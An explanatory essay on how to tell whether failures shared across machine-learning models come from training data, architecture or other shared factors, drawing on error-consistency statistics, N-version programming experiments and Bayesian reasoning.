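# Using cross-model transfer of failures to separate data causes from architecture causes

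## What a shared failure is and what could have caused it

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following hand-written rules. Models from different developers often fail on the same inputs, even when they differ in architecture, which is the design of the network. The cause of a shared failure determines whether the data or the architecture needs to change. Retraining a large model to find the cause is expensive, and outsiders usually cannot do it, so people often run a cheaper test and check whether a failure found on one model also occurs on others. If it does, they tend to conclude that the training data caused it and not the architecture.

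Papers from 2026 draw quite different conclusions from much the same observation. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V3.2) write programs for 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling, packing and routing. In one version of the task, each model turned an English description into a list of constraints, and a standard solver searched for the solution. Wang and colleagues then inspected by hand the twelve problems with the most rule-breaking answers. All three models had failed in this way on five of the twelve, and those five supplied about three-fifths of the rule-breaking answers. They call this "strong evidence" of a fault in the problem statements: unclear output formats, long lists of constraints, or a familiar name that prompts the wrong template. Their own counts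 are more mixed, since only one model failed on another five of the twelve.

In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) look for an explanation in the makeup of the models instead. They collected wrong answers to mathematics questions from small and large models in two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, had another model label the kinds of mistake, and ranked the kinds by frequency. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the combined ranking for the small Qwen models scored 0.91 against the ranking for the largest one, and the Llama family scored 0.88. Across families, the scores fell to 0.46 and 0.43. Wu and colleagues suggest "shared inductive biases", roughly a common tendency towards certain solutions, which they call only a plausible explanation. Because the scores compare kinds of mistake, two models could have identical rankings without ever missing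 the same question.

Other papers interpret shared failures differently. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) attribute the pixels that ten architectures all misclassify to ambiguity in the data. In *VakyArth* (2026), a test of implied meaning in Indian languages, all four models failed the same 24.7% of the inference items, and the paper treats these items as points where pragmatic reasoning itself breaks down. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculations and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between the models' records of right and wrong answers. Because the overlap was only partial, they concluded that each model has distinct inductive biases.

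### What goes into a model

Nearly all the models discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. The *architecture* is the plan of the arithmetic, including how many layers there are, how wide they are, and how they connect. Most current language models use some version of the transformer architecture. *Training data* are the examples used to set the weights. For an image classifier, an example is a picture labeled with the right answer, and for a language model, it is mostly a stretch of text.

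The *objective* is the score that training tries to improve, such as how well the model predicts the next piece of text. The *optimiser* is the procedure that adjusts the model's weights in small steps to improve that score. Training usually starts from random weights, and the *random seed* is the number that determines those weights and other random choices, such as the order of the examples. Changing only the seed produces a model with the same recipe but slightly different mistakes.

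Language models also need a *tokenizer*, which splits text into the pieces (tokens) that the network processes. As Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite*, one tokenizer may split "dogs" into "dog" and "s" while another keeps the word whole. A network that uses the first tokenizer has to combine the two tokens itself to represent the plural.

Many settings of a model's weights fit the same training data equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. *Inductive bias* is the tendency of a learning method to reach some of these solutions rather than others. It depends on the objective and the optimiser as well as the architecture. Wu and colleagues list tokenizers, pretraining (the first long pass over general text) and instruction tuning (later practice on requests and replies) alongside architecture as things that models of one family share. Part of what they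 call inductive bias may therefore come from data.

*Failure transfer* means that an input, or a kind of input, that makes one model fail also makes another fail, whatever the cause and whether or not their wrong answers match. Some transfer happens by chance. Two models that are each wrong half the time will both be wrong on about a quarter of the inputs even if their errors are independent. Researchers therefore use measures such as error consistency that count only the agreement beyond what the models' accuracies alone would produce.

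### Causes as things one could change

A failure has a *data cause* if changing something in the training or test data would remove it without a change to the architecture. It has an *architecture cause* if changing part of the network's design would remove it without a change to the data. It has *another shared cause* if changing something else the failing models have in common would remove it.

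*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) established a data cause by changing one model's training data, without needing a second model. The language model Tülu 3 sometimes denies true facts. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that he did not invent it. Its training data included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, each with a reply that rejects the premise. Murray and colleagues trained some versions of the model on fewer of these questions, and others with extra examples that confirm true inventions. Both changes made the false denials rarer.

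For an architecture cause, the cleanest evidence is a proof. Transformers copy passages almost perfectly up to some length and then abruptly fail, and this happens even to large ones with special training in copying. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, explain it by counting. Computers store numbers to a finite precision, so a network cannot tell apart two prompts whose internal representations differ by less than some small amount $\varepsilon$. Suppose the prompt has $m$ tokens, each token becomes a list of $d$ numbers, and none of those numbers exceeds $r$ in size. Then the network can distinguish at most

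$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

prompts. If the model always picks the likeliest next token, each prompt leads to one output, so this is also a ceiling on the number of outputs. But a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens allows $|V|^n$ sequences of length $n$, and once

$$n > \frac{d\,\ln(1+2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln |V|}\,m$$

there are more sequences than outputs. Some sequences are then out of reach for every prompt of that length. The ceiling exists whatever the training data. A wider network, with a larger $d$, raises it. Across several architectures and sizes, the limits that Meyer and colleagues measured came within a factor of ten of the formula.

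One failure can have both kinds of cause. Suppose a misleading pattern in the data does harm only in networks whose architecture makes it easy to learn. Either cleaning the data or changing the architecture would remove the failure, so there is no point in asking which is the real cause. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gives some reason to expect this to be common. Large pretrained language models succeeded on tasks where small transformers trained from scratch failed, and failed on others where the small ones succeeded. The paper concludes that abilities depend jointly on architecture, data and training recipe. Other failures go away only when both causes are fixed. If a transformer has had no practice at long copying and its architecture also rules out the longest copies, an experiment that tried only one repair at a time would find neither cause.

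The definitions also need a restriction, because almost any failure would go away if someone added the failing question and its answer to the training data, and nearly every failure would then have a data cause. The change is informative only if it targets something identified beforehand (these 250 questions, that missing kind of photograph) and the improvement appears on new inputs.

### Four meanings of "it comes from the data"

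The simplest cause of a shared failure is a wrong label in the training data. If enough photographs of huskies are labeled "wolf", a model trained on them will call huskies wolves. Language models mostly don't train on labels like these, but they do imitate sample replies, which can be bad. Murray and colleagues found simple requests with oddly literary replies in Tülu 3's training data, and the finished model sometimes answers simple requests in the same style. Better training data would fix either fault. A wrong label in the *test* also makes every competent model "fail" together, but the fix is to correct the test, because retraining the models to agree with it would make them worse.

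Models can share a failure because the input lacks information they need. One question in the benchmark by Herambourg and colleagues asks for the adult weight of a puppy that weighs 3 kg at six weeks. The expected answer, 57.32 lb, comes from dividing the weight by the age in weeks and multiplying by 52, but the question includes neither this formula nor the breed. The kidney-exchange problem in the study by Wang and colleagues has the same defect. Its description does not specify how to record a patient and donor with no match. All three models recorded such pairs as matched to themselves, and the checking program rejected that. Practice on the benchmark's conventions might raise the score, but it makes more sense to fix the test. A defect like this may not show up in every model, because a model can guess correctly. In a routing problem from the same study, a zero in the input stood for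 a free move. GPT-5.3-Codex's program read it as a missing road and went wrong on 29 instances, Gemini's went wrong on 22, and the audit counted no such errors for DeepSeek's.

A third possibility is a misleading correlation, in which a pattern accompanies the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, 85% of them in a single set of programming exercises, and Murray and colleagues found that the model will produce code in reply to formally worded requests that did not ask for any. Fixing this kind of failure requires changing the training data, by removing or balancing examples. The failure on the travelling-purchaser problem in the solver study looks similar. Two of the models forced the route through every city, as in the famous travelling-salesman problem, although the description included all the necessary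 information and allowed the purchaser to skip some cities. Wang and colleagues attribute both this failure and the one on the kidney problem to the problem statements, but the purchaser problem probably calls for different training and the kidney problem for a clearer question.

Finally, training examples may be missing or rare. Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralis v0.1*, showed three commercial models a picture of camphor cubes, which are poisonous, and asked "Can I eat this?" in Tamil. All three models mistook the cubes for sugar, and Parrish and colleagues infer a "shared training-data blindspot". If they are right, the remedy is more training examples of camphor. But white cubes can look a lot like sugar, and the models could also have made the same mistake because nothing in the picture distinguishes the two. In that case, more examples of camphor would do little good.

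### From "not the architecture" to "the data"

The simple inference from transfer is that if a failure appears in models with different architectures, the architecture did not cause it, and therefore the data did.

The first step overlooks how much "different" networks can share. Networks from two companies can differ in many details and still both be transformers, in which case the ceiling on outputs applies to both. A failure at long copying would then transfer between them even if neither company's data was at fault. The same reasoning would also rule out data as a cause whenever the models were trained on different datasets. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) applies it to both architecture and data. It reports a counting failure in three model families with different architectures and training data, and concludes that the failure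 is not an artifact of any architecture or training recipe. That leaves few possible causes, but it overlooks what the models have in common. Their architectures may share the relevant part, and two datasets with different mixtures can still contain many of the same web pages.

The second step fails if the models share something besides data, such as a tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues note that the tokenizer in Google's T5 models cannot represent curly braces, which makes T5 a poor fit for many programming languages. Neither new layers nor more code in the training data would fix that. Developers also reuse tokenizers, as Meta did with GPT-2's in its OPT models, so models from different developers can share a weakness that comes from the tokenizer. To isolate the effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with the same architecture, data sources and starting weights but different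 tokenizers, and the models' performance differed notably. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because each model got the same number of tokens and some tokenizers fit more text into a token. The amount of text therefore ranged from about 100 to 471 gigabytes. A check on four models trained on equal amounts of text supported the design.

Models can also share a failure because they share starting weights. Tülu 3 was trained further from Llama 3.1, so a fault in both may have been inherited from Llama's weights. Weak models can also fail in the same places because they lack ability, which can look like a common cause. Among the twelve models in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), the weaker open-weight ones overlapped most in their failures, which the paper attributes to both an ability threshold and the origin of the models' training. Comparisons of released models usually don't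 separate these causes. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which uses one model per type of architecture, lists training data, tokenizer, context length (how much text the model can take in), size, alignment training and the software that runs the model as factors it cannot separate from architecture.

The cause a study infers from a shared failure depends on what it assumes the models have in common, as two studies of rival companies' models show. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) finds that four models distort facts about the world's writing systems in nearly the same way, with an average correlation of 0.94, and attributes this to web text as the one thing they share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds that the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, and lists overlapping web text, similar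 training on human ratings, and the common transformer design as possible causes. Both papers report correlated errors, but the second considers more of what the models share, which makes its explanation more believable.

People also make the reverse inference and take a failure that does not transfer as a sign that the data are fine. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), a study of how language models represent communities that live across national borders, makes both inferences. Three of its probes failed in all four main combinations of model and language. Only one of these, about the Lahu people, also failed in all six further combinations, and the paper treats only that one as a possible gap in language models' training data generally. It classes the other two as limitations of the two main models. That may be correct, but those limitations could still come from the data, if both models'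 developers happened to lack the same documents and other developers had them.

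## How much overlap to expect when inputs differ in difficulty

If two models each get 10% of inputs wrong and their errors are independent, both fail on 1% of inputs and both succeed on 81%. They are therefore both right or both wrong on 82% of inputs, even though they share no particular flaw.

The formula for *error consistency*, or kappa, starts from this chance agreement. If the models' error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, independent errors would make them agree on a share

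$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

of the inputs. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share on which they actually agree, then

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Kappa is 0 for independent errors, 1 for two models that fail on exactly the same inputs, and negative for models that tend to fail in different places. It doesn't measure whether the wrong answers match. It is also hard to interpret when the models differ in accuracy. If one is wrong on 10% of inputs and the other on 20%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.62, even if the weaker model fails on every input that the stronger one gets wrong.

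Independent errors, which would give a score of zero, are a sensible baseline only if all inputs are equally hard. Inputs usually differ in difficulty, so the fact that pairs of image classifiers usually score well above zero doesn't by itself show that they share a flaw.

### Why separately written programs fail together

The mathematics of this problem comes from software engineering. Engineers who needed very reliable programs, for aircraft or railway signals, sometimes used *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program without talking to each other, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. If versions failed independently, two programs that each fail once in a thousand uses would fail together only once in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this calculation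 is almost always too optimistic.

They imagined the whole population of programs that teams might write for a given task. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of that population that fails on it. This is the *difficulty function*. Now draw two programs from the population at random, independently of each other. On a fixed input $x$, each fails with probability $\theta(x)$, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. To get overall rates, average over the inputs, giving more weight to those that come up more often. A single program fails at the rate $E[\theta]$, where $E$ stands for this average, and two programs fail together at the rate $E[\theta^2]$. The variance of any quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

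$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

Here $(E[\theta])^2$ is the chance rate, and the variance is the excess over it. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if $\theta$ is the same for every input (apart from inputs that never occur). So if some inputs are harder than others, even programs drawn independently will fail together more often than the chance rate.

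The excess can be large. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.82 on a tenth of the inputs and 0.02 on the rest. The average error rate is

$$0.1\times0.82+0.9\times0.02=0.10,$$

and the joint failure rate is

$$0.1\times0.82^2+0.9\times0.02^2=0.0676.$$

Two models from this population fail together on 6.76% of inputs instead of 1%. They are both right on 86.76%, so they agree on 93.52%, and kappa is $(0.9352-0.82)/(1-0.82)=0.64$. There is also a shortcut. If $m$ is the average error rate, the formula for kappa simplifies to

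$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{m(1-m)},$$

which here is $0.0576/0.09$, or 0.64 again. It reaches 1 when every input defeats either all the models or none of them.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give an intuitive explanation in *Modelling software design diversity*. One program's failure on an unknown input is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the next program more likely to fail too. In the example, the hard tenth of the inputs produces 82% of all failures. Once one model has failed, the probability that a second fails on the same input rises from 10% to about 68%.

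The relative gap widens as more models are added. By chance alone, three models would all fail on 0.1% of inputs, and five on 0.001%. In this population the figures are 5.5% and 3.7%. A question that five models from five developers all get wrong may therefore be just one of the harder questions rather than an unlikely coincidence. For the same reason, the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong shrinks slowly as the pool grows.

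The excess depends on how much difficulty varies, and a low error rate does not guarantee independence. Eckhardt and Lee made up a distribution of difficulty that they thought reasonable for real software. In this distribution, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A typical program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. Two programs fail together on about six inputs in a million, which is roughly 145 times the chance rate. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take seventeen of these programs, whereas assuming independence predicts five.

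Yet kappa for this population is only about 0.03, because when one program fails, another still succeeds about 97% of the time. When errors are rare, joint failures can be many times more common than expected by chance even though most failures still happen alone. Studies of reliable software tend to report the ratio of observed to expected joint failures, so their results can sound more dramatic than a kappa from the same data.

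### The population behind the difficulty function

The difficulty $\theta(x)$ depends on both the input and how people or machines produced the programs. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented task that has five inputs and four programs. Only one program fails on the fifth input, and teams write that program 30% of the time, so the input's difficulty is 0.3. If teams worked in a way that never produced that program, the difficulty would fall to zero even though the input was the same.

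In machine learning, the population might be all the models that could be trained on a particular dataset with different architectures and random seeds. Suppose that the hard tenth of the inputs in the earlier example consists of photographs of huskies, and that most huskies in the training data are labeled as wolves. If 82% of the models then fail on huskies, kappa is 0.64. The failure rate and kappa could be the same if the labels were correct but the photographs were too blurred to tell a husky from a wolf, or if every architecture in the population shrank its input until the distinguishing details disappeared.

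Difficulty is therefore compatible with a data cause, though people sometimes treat the hardness of the inputs as a reason to rule out the training data. If every model in the population learned from the same data, $\theta$ already includes any effect of those data. The formula gives the overlap to expect when more models fail on some inputs than on others, but it doesn't explain why they do.

### Two populations and shared parts

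One way to learn more is to compare models from different populations. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, did this for programs that teams write by different methods, for example in different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$. If one program comes from each population, both fail on a fixed input with probability $\theta_A(x)\theta_B(x)$, and averaging over the inputs gives

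$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that everything in this model depends on that term. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so joint failures can be rarer than they would be under independence. Suppose both populations have the difficulty values from the earlier example, but a different tenth of the inputs is hard for each. Then the joint failure rate is 0.36%, compared with 1% under independence, and kappa is about −0.07. If the same tenth is hard for both, the rate returns to 6.76%.

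Population A could be convolutional networks (an older image design that scans a picture with small filters) and population B transformers, both trained on the same photographs. A clearly positive covariance would mean that mostly the same photographs are hard for both designs. That is evidence against a cause specific to convolutional networks, but not against a cause the two populations share, such as the photographs, the labels or the objective.

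Models can also share starting weights, for example when several developers *fine-tune* (train further) the same pretrained network, or *backbone*, on their own data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how this affects shared failures, such as several banks all rejecting the same loan applicants.

Take one input $x$, and let $q_{x,B}$ be the probability that a model fails on it after fine-tuning from backbone $B$. Assume that, once the backbone is fixed, the fine-tuning runs are independent. Then $k$ models with the same backbone all fail with probability $E_B[q_{x,B}^k]$, where $E_B$ averages over the backbones that the developers might have started from. If each model had its own separately trained backbone, the probability would be $(E_B[q_{x,B}])^k$. Cohen and colleagues point out that

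$$E_B\!\left[q_{x,B}^{\,k}\right]\ \ge\ \left(E_B[q_{x,B}]\right)^k.$$

Sharing a backbone can raise the probability that all the models fail, but cannot lower it. For example, suppose that models built on half of all backbones fail on some input 90% of the time, and models built on the other half fail on it 10% of the time. Two models with separate backbones both fail on it with probability 0.25. If they share a backbone, the probability is 0.41.

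This is the same argument as Eckhardt and Lee's, with backbones in place of inputs, and the two fit together. Write $\bar q_x$ for the average of $q_{x,B}$ over backbones and $m$ for the overall error rate. Averaged over all inputs, two models with a shared backbone fail together at the rate

$$m^2+\mathrm{Var}_x(\bar q_x)+E_x\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_B(q_{x,B})\right].$$

With separate backbones, the last term disappears, so subtracting the rate for pairs with separate backbones from the rate for pairs that share one gives the overlap that comes from the backbone. But the last term includes only features that differ between backbones. If every backbone learned from the same web pages, and those pages contain the same mistake, the mistake's effect is in $\mathrm{Var}_x(\bar q_x)$, mixed with the effects of blurred photographs and everything else that makes an input hard for all the models.

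Cohen and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to a shared training sample, and they work out a case in which the sample is the cause. In this case, a small group of qualified applicants makes up a fraction $p$ of the population. A sample of $tn$ people, where $n = 1/p$, contains none of them with probability $(1-p)^{tn}$, which is about 37% when $t = 1$. If the shared sample lacks the group, all the banks' models may reject its members, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified applicants. If three banks collected separate samples of that size, the chance that all three samples lacked the group would be only about 5%. With one shared sample, reducing the risk from 37% to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data.

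Retraining on the same sample with new random seeds would not help here, because changing the seed does not add the missing applicants. It does help when the failure depends on the seed, which Cohen and colleagues treat as a separate source of shared error from the sample. Retraining is an easy check for anyone who has the data. A failure that appears with only some seeds is unlikely to come entirely from a gap in the sample, while one that persists with every seed could equally come from such a gap, the architecture or the task.

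### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of independence, though it did not involve machine learning. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program in Pascal. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, using fifteen geometric conditions such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students could not discuss the work with each other but could consult any books. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

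Six of the programs never failed, and the others each succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that only about 126 such tests would be expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. A program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all 323 tests that one University of Virginia program failed. If their failures were independent, the expected overlap between these two programs would be less than one test.

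The overlap was still far from complete. About four-fifths of the individual failures happened on tests that every other program passed, although one unreliable program produced around half of the failures.

Knight and Leveson also looked for the mistakes behind the failures, and two examples show that programs with the same mistake don't always fail on the same tests. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference with perfect arithmetic but sometimes does with rounding. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. In another case, programmers checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the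 first program failed on all 37 of those tests too. Comparing failures input by input would therefore detect the shared mistake about 180-degree angles but mostly miss the one about cosines.

Knight and Leveson's programmers had no common training dataset in the machine-learning sense, and nobody had copied anyone else's program, so a shared task is evidently enough to produce overlap well above chance. Knight and Leveson doubted that unclear wording caused the overlap. Researchers had already used the specification in an earlier experiment and corrected its ambiguities, and Knight and Leveson believed that none of the common faults came from a defect in it. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that common mistakes may be the kind most likely to survive testing. When they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were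 "surprisingly similar".

Shared education could also explain common faults, since education is arguably a kind of training data. All the programmers had taken courses in mathematics and computer science, and some may have used the same textbooks. Knight and Leveson answer that the group was quite diverse, with earlier degrees in subjects from astronomy to management science, and that in their first analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities. The habits of one department are therefore an unlikely cause, but the difficulty function for this population still reflects what programmers typically learn, or fail to learn, about geometry and rounding.

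### The same test with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and run code. The researchers gave the 1986 specification to five such systems, running 23 language models between them, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently.

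Nearly all of this overlap comes from one group of inputs. Two or more Python programs failed together on 419 tests, and the count was the same for the Rust programs and for the Pascal programs. Across all the programs, only 429 tests had two or more failures, so any two of the languages must have at least 409 of these tests in common. Changing the agent also made little difference. Ron and colleagues calculated the correlation between failure records for each pair of programs in which both failed at least once. The correlation was exactly 1, meaning that the two programs failed on exactly the same tests, for 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems and 34 of 52 pairs from the same system.

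Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle.

Ron and colleagues say that most of the errors come from weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis supports this only in part. They found a real ambiguity in two other conditions, where the specification didn't say which of two equivalent angles to compare, and the rounding rule made the choice matter. The circle mistake occurs in a part of the specification that is hard but unambiguous, and the programs calculate something other than what is specified. Clearer wording might fix the angle errors,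 but fixing the circle mistake requires better geometry from the programmer.

This makes it more plausible that the task caused the shared failures, because earlier analysis of the human programs also found shared faults concentrated in geometric calculations. If people and language models fail in the same area, that area is probably hard. But language models learn to program largely from code that people wrote. If human programmers often confuse the two circles, models may have learned the confusion from their code. In that case, the task caused the human error and the training data passed it on to the models. Ron and colleagues list shared training data and overlapping model families among the confounders in their design. The programming problem has also been public since the 1980s, so some models may have seen attempts at it. The 1986 study did not have this weakness, and in that respect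 it remains better evidence about the effect of a shared task.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write solutions to 224 small programming-contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests. For each pair of the remaining faulty programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five of the same ten, the expected number of shared failures is two.

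On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. For edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows, the figure was 71.8%. Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems partly because their specifications are precise, so ambiguous wording is unlikely to explain much of the overlap.

However, the chance baseline treats all tests of a problem as equally likely to cause a failure, a limitation Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to reduce it by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately, but tests still differ in difficulty within each group. Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts an excess over chance whenever tests differ in difficulty, even for programs with nothing in common but the task. The 65.9% is therefore roughly what one would expect, and is weak evidence about whether the models share a flaw.

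Comparing different kinds of pair is more informative, because all the pairs face the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues scored each pair of programs by how many standard deviations its overlap lay above chance. The average on ordinary tests was 2.04. Pairs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs from different models, and the gap was 0.78 on edge cases. Prompt style made almost no difference. Two programs from one model share its architecture, weights and training data, so the gap measures the combined effect of all three. Most of the overlap remained when the models were different. This remaining overlap includes the effects of test difficulty and of anything the twelve models learned in common.

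Nogueira and colleagues then inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand, and again found that the same mistake does not always produce the same failures. In one problem about how values connect on a grid, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, although most of the programs had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. So low overlap between models is weak evidence that they fail for different reasons.

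They also consider whether the contest problems, which date from 2021, were in the models' training data. They think memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the overlap, because only failed programs were compared, and because the strongest models had the least similar failures, whereas memorisation should have made them the most similar. These are good arguments against memorised answers, but weaker ones against bad habits that many models could have learned from the same code. In one problem, 254 programs ran out of time on large inputs because they repeated a step where a single calculation would do. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models never made the mistake. Perhaps the weaker models had seen too many simple loops in training, or perhaps they could not find the quicker solution. To find out, someone would have to retrain one of those models on code with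 fewer such loops and check whether it still runs out of time on new problems of the same kind.

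## How far a shared failure should shift belief towards a data cause

How much a second model's failure should shift belief about the cause depends on how likely that failure was under each possible cause. The possible causes here are the training data (D), the architecture (A), and something else the models share (O), such as the tokenizer or the objective. A wrong answer key or an ambiguous question is also a data cause, but D excludes these because they cause failures however a model was trained, and so look like O when models are compared. We assume for now that exactly one of the three causes is responsible.

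The *likelihood ratio* of D to A is the probability of transfer if D is true, divided by the probability of transfer if A is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio:

$$\frac{P(D\mid T)}{P(A\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid D)}{P(T\mid A)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(A)},$$

where $T$ stands for transfer. A ratio of 8 turns even odds into odds of 8 to 1. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds alone, so a transfer that both hypotheses predicted equally well is no evidence between them, however striking it looks.

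### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone starts with beliefs of 0.4 in D, 0.4 in A and 0.2 in O, and tests a second model with the same training data and a different architecture. If the data are at fault, the second model will probably fail too, say with probability 0.8. The same goes for another shared cause. If the first architecture is at fault, the probability is only 0.1. The overall probability of transfer is then

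$$0.4\times0.8+0.4\times0.1+0.2\times0.8=0.52.$$

If the failure does transfer, the new belief in D is its share of this total, $0.32/0.52$, or about 0.62. O rises to 0.31, and A falls to 0.08, which nearly rules out the architecture. But D is still twice as probable as O, as it was before the test, because transfer was equally likely under both. Testing ten more architectures trained on the same data wouldn't change that ratio. Even if those tests ruled out A completely, D could rise only to $0.4/0.6$, or 0.67.

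To separate D from O, we need a model for which they predict different results, such as one with the original architecture but different training data. Suppose the failure transfers to this model with probability 0.1 under D and 0.8 under A or O. If the failure does not transfer, the probability of D rises to 0.88.

| | D | A | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| The failure transfers to a new architecture with the same data | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
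| It then disappears with the original architecture and new data | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

If the failure had persisted in the second test, O would have risen to 0.67 and D would have dropped to 0.17. So the strongest evidence for a data cause in this example comes from a failure that does not transfer. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) similarly note that a scientific model's result that breaks down when the assumptions change can be at least as valuable as one that holds.

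The calculation assumes that the two tests are independent once the cause is fixed, and its accuracy depends on the guessed probabilities. Of these, the 0.1 is the easiest to get wrong. If the two architectures have a lot in common, an architecture cause might carry over with probability 0.4. The likelihood ratio then falls from 8 to 2, and the first test raises D only to 0.50.

Philosophers of science use the term *robustness analysis* for obtaining the same result by several methods and asking what explains it. Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that a new method adds support when the favoured explanation predicts the result and a rival not yet ruled out predicts its absence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Pollen from other plants also jiggled, which ruled out the unusual shape of the first grains as the cause. Powdered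 minerals jiggled too, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments were nearly identical, but each was useful because it changed the one thing that a rival explanation depended on. By the same logic, the best second model is a close copy of the first with one thing changed.

Searching the training data can also help separate D from O. Murray and colleagues reason that if a model learned a behaviour from its data, it should be possible to trace the behaviour to a specific pattern there. A match is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a large text collection contains something resembling almost any failure. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, treats an association between a failure and certain training examples as supporting evidence about where to look, and treats retraining as the test of whether those examples matter.

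### What each comparison can exclude

A second model that differs only in its seed does not separate D from A. Both hypotheses predict transfer equally well, so the ratio is 1 and the beliefs stay at 0.4 each, however many such models are tested.

| What is new in the second model | If the failure transfers | If the failure disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | Counts against an accident of one run; D, A and O all remain | The failure depends partly on chance; no evidence between D and A |
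| Architecture only | Counts against A; D and O remain | Counts against D and O, provided the original model still fails with new seeds |
| Data only | Counts against D; A and O remain | Counts against A and O, with the same proviso about seeds |
| Both architecture and data | Counts against D and A; O remains, including faults in the test | Counts against O; D and A remain |
| Another company's model, data unknown | Counts against a quirk of one company's model; D, A and O remain | Excludes very little, since almost anything may differ |

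When a failure transfers to a model with both new data and a new architecture, it suggests a cause other than either, though people are often most impressed by this kind of transfer. Suppose transfer has probability 0.1 under a data cause (D), 0.1 under an architecture cause (A) and 0.8 under some other cause (O). Transfer then raises O from 0.2 to 0.67 and lowers D and A from 0.4 to 0.17 each. That is a reason to look at the objective, the tokenizer or the test itself.

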